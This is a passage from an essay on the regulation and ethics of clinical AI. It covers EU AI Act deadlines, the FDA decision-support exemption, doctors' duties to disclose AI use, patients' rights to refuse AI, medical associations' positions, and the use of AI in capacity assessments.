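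Awareness of bias may not help much. In the Pakistani trial, trained physicians still did worse when ChatGPT's answers contained planted errors. In the later trial, warnings on particular answers helped. The design of the screen may therefore matter more than a paragraph in the manual about bias.

None of this binds makers of medical devices yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). The amending law, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) dates to 27 July 2026, moved this to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by the time of the update. The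 rules for emergency triage software, which is on a different list in the Act, apply from 2 December 2027.

The rules could change again before 2028. Device makers did not get the exemption that machinery makers won in the 2026 negotiations, and MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) records the industry's disappointment. However, Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes a mechanism they did get for limiting the Act's requirements where device law already has similar ones. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). In a September press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the association of German TÜV testing companies warned that the AI Act might no longer cover medical devices at all. Its members test products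 for a living, so they have an interest in strict rules, but Article 14 could well be narrower for hospitals by the time it applies.

### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device partly because a clinician can review its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 sets four conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces. It must work with medical information about patients or with general medical knowledge. It must support or advise a health professional. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis of its recommendations independently, and the maker must not intend her to rely primarily on them.

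The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the revision, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions still does not qualify for the exemption, because a clinician would have no time to review the reasons for its recommendation.

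If the surgeon could offer either an amputation or a smaller operation, the program that displayed "operate" beside Mrs Candura's record would be more likely to pass the FDA's test by listing both. But somebody has to judge whether only one option is appropriate, and the answer may depend on how much a patient minds losing a leg. A developer who thinks only survival matters could sincerely conclude that amputation is the only reasonable recommendation. The program would then pass the FDA's test despite containing a value judgement that the surgeon might not notice.

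The exemption also depends on what the software lets a doctor do, which may differ from what she does. Physicians in the dermatology study could read the passages behind each answer, but they still sometimes switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. A product whose reasoning is easy to inspect can still mislead people who don't inspect it closely or who misjudge it.

The exemption does not cover chatbots for patients, because patients are not health professionals. A consent chatbot that only explained an operation might still not count as a device. But if it told the woman with the gangrenous foot which operation to have, its maker could not avoid regulation by arguing that she could review its reasons.

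### Telling the patient

In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a Note in the *Michigan Law Review*, Lee Rodriguez argues that the disclosure standard in *Canterbury v. Spence* covers AI's part in a diagnosis too. The Note opens with a patient whose trusted doctor tells her that an MRI scan shows no tumour. Weeks later she discovers that an algorithm had ruled out the cancer. The argument is roughly this:

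1. A doctor must disclose facts that a reasonable patient would consider significant when deciding about care.
2. Courts already treat the identity and role of the person making a judgement as relevant to the patient's autonomy, for example when one surgeon replaces another, a trainee takes part or a hospital outsources the reading of a scan.
3. Software that materially shapes a diagnosis plays a similar role.
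4. So the doctor must disclose it.

Rodriguez proposes that doctors be required to acknowledge their use of AI once it plays a meaningful part in their judgement, rather than serving as a background tool. They would not have to explain how the software works, let the patient veto it or offer an alternative without it.

Critics reject the third step. Doctors draw on many things they never mention to patients. The law professor Glenn Cohen's examples include vague memories of lectures, recent journal articles and the outcomes of the last 30 patients. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?* (Hatherley, 2025) uses Cohen's comparison to argue that a doctor does nothing wrong by not telling patients about software that only supports her decisions.

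But a program that reports "no tumour" is more like a colleague who has looked at the patient's scan than like a lecture, which contains no conclusion about that scan. Doctors also ask colleagues for quick, informal opinions without telling the patient, so the comparison supports disclosure only when the software played a large part. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen himself identifies a few situations in which American consent law might require disclosure, such as when the patient asks, when the software is especially opaque or has an outsized role, or when the hospital uses it to cut costs. He is not certain that the law requires disclosure even in these situations.

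Another way to decide what matters to patients is to ask them. Findley and colleagues proposed that information is material if disclosing it would change many patients' decisions. Hatherley answers that in a homophobic society this test would force gay doctors to disclose their sexuality, which is a good reason not to let surveys settle the question. He also thinks a reasonable patient would not mind AI, because people's aversion to algorithms persists even when the algorithms do better. This argument is less convincing, because a patient could accept that a program is accurate and still reasonably object that it ranks survival above being able to walk.

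British law might require disclosure more often, because *Montgomery* also covers whatever the doctor knows would matter to the particular patient. If a patient has told her surgeon that she does not want computers involved in her care, the surgeon would struggle to claim that the program's role was immaterial to her.

Bias is a separate reason to disclose the use of AI. Bridges argues in *Race in the Machine* that doctors should tell patients when they rely on AI that probably encodes racial inequities. Hatherley thinks that hospitals should fix such software or stop using it, and that requiring disclosure of a program's biases but not of doctors' own would be inconsistent. He also fears that a hospital could put a paragraph about AI in its admission form, use a badly tested program, and later excuse itself by saying that the patient had known. He is right that a warning does not make a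 bad program acceptable, but a patient whose hospital uses one has, if anything, more reason to want to know.

Since January 2025, California's Assembly Bill 3030 has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to label messages about a patient's clinical information if generative AI wrote them, and to explain how to reach a human. A message needs no label if a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. This exception gives hospitals a reason to have professionals review the messages, but it relies on them to do so carefully.

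Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. A second state law, in force since January 2026, requires a provider to disclose the use of AI in a health service or treatment by the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The provider may tell the patient's personal representative instead, which matters when the patient cannot understand the disclosure.

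### A right to refuse AI

Disclosure is more useful to patients who can act on it. The philosopher Thomas Ploug and his colleagues have proposed that patients should have rights to consent to AI in their care, to get a second opinion, and to refuse AI. In earlier work, Ploug and Søren Holm defended the right to refuse by arguing that patients may act on rational concerns about the future, such as the fear that AI will outmatch doctors or that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis. They considered a concern rational if the patient could give a consistent explanation of how society might end up in a bad state, and if that explanation fit the scientific evidence and the judgement of informed people.

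Hatherley distinguishes two versions of this right. The weak version lets a patient refuse diagnosis or treatment planning done entirely by software, and the strong version lets her refuse any that involves software. He argues that the reasoning behind the strong version would also let patients opt out of managed care, since people have long had rational concerns about how American insurers manage it, yet nobody thinks patients have that right. The strong version would also become impractical, because a hospital whose X-ray machines have AI built in would have to keep a second set for patients who object, and pay for them with money it could spend on other care. Ploug and Holm's fallback is that such a patient could demand less AI instead of none.

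The objection about cost, though strong for X-ray machines, is weak for conversations, because a hospital that uses a program to ask patients about their wishes needs no second set of equipment for someone who would rather talk to a nurse. The weak version is close to Article 22, and Hatherley does not attack it, since his argument concerns software that supports a clinician. A right to a second opinion might be the most practical of the three, because the hospital would not need to know exactly where it has used AI. However, a second doctor who relies on the same program may repeat its mistake.

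### What doctors' organisations want to keep

The American College of Physicians (ACP), the largest medical specialty organisation in the United States, argued in ACP (2024) that AI should complement doctors' decisions and not supplant them. It published a fuller ethics paper in September 2026. According to epocrates' summary, *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the paper focuses on what an individual doctor owes an individual patient, whereas most earlier guidance concerned how institutions should manage algorithms. Under the paper's guidance, AI must support the doctor-patient relationship and promote the physician's independent judgement instead of replacing it. Autonomous AI should be rare, limited to simple, low-risk decisions, and always able to bring in a clinician.

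The ACP gives two main reasons. The first is the relationship between patients and clinicians. epocrates reports that the paper cites a survey in which nearly 60 per cent of Americans worried that AI would worsen their relationships with clinicians. (The paper's guiding principles are relationality, self-governance and competence, though the press release, ACP (2026), prints the first as "Rationality".) The second reason is loss of skill. The ACP treats this as an ethical problem as well as a training problem, because patients suffer if doctors can no longer catch a program's errors. This reason depends on doctors being able to catch those errors now, and the evidence on that is mixed.

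The ACP's position on disclosure is closer to Rodriguez's than to Hatherley's. It thinks doctors should err towards telling patients while AI is new and the public is uneasy, though it does not expect them to document every detail of every model. A doctor might start by mentioning that software is recording the appointment and explaining what happens to the data. The ACP also wants doctors to spend any time that AI saves on their patients, not on fitting in more appointments.

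The American Medical Association (AMA) leaves more room for software. It holds that a system's clinical authority should depend on evidence, so software could be given more authority as the evidence improves. The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, revised its statement on AI in October 2025. It wants a physician in the loop with the final say over clinical decisions, and it prefers the term "augmented" intelligence to stress that software should assist doctors.

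The three organisations would disagree if a program became clearly better than doctors at some judgement. The AMA's principle would favour giving the program more authority. The ACP would object unless the decision was simple and low-risk, and the World Medical Association would still want a doctor to have the final say. All three speak for doctors, who would lose work and status if software took over. Their arguments may still be right, but patients' organisations might reserve different decisions to people. A patient might care more about whether anyone can overrule her refusal than about whether a doctor keeps the final say over her scan.

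### Where capacity fits

None of the laws described here mentions the assessment of capacity, and neither does the ACP's announcement of its paper or the epocrates summary. The AMA and the World Medical Association concentrate on clinical decisions in general. The rules that do reserve this judgement to a person are mostly older and do not concern AI. They include the Mental Capacity Act and the Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act, a 1993 model law that several American states adopted. Under the model law, the patient's primary physician normally determines whether she has capacity.

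These rules specify who makes the finding, but not how much of it that person may take from a program, because their drafters had no reason to think about software. A physician who copied "lacks capacity" from a screen into the record would formally have made the determination, and the patient would have to show that the physician had not really made it.

Most of the debate about disclosure assumes a patient who will use the information to decide about treatment. A woman whom doctors have found incapable no longer makes that decision, but she, her daughter or an advocate may want to challenge the finding, perhaps because the program used a note from a night when she was delirious. To do that, they would need to know about the program. Cohen's comparison with half-remembered lectures is weak here, because no lecture contains a conclusion about her that she could dispute.

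Current rules would only partly help her. In Britain, the right to information about an automated decision applies only if no human was meaningfully involved, so it would not cover a doctor who spoke to her for ten minutes and then used the score as the deciding factor. In Texas, the provider would have to tell her or her representative that it had used AI, but would not have to disclose the program's result.
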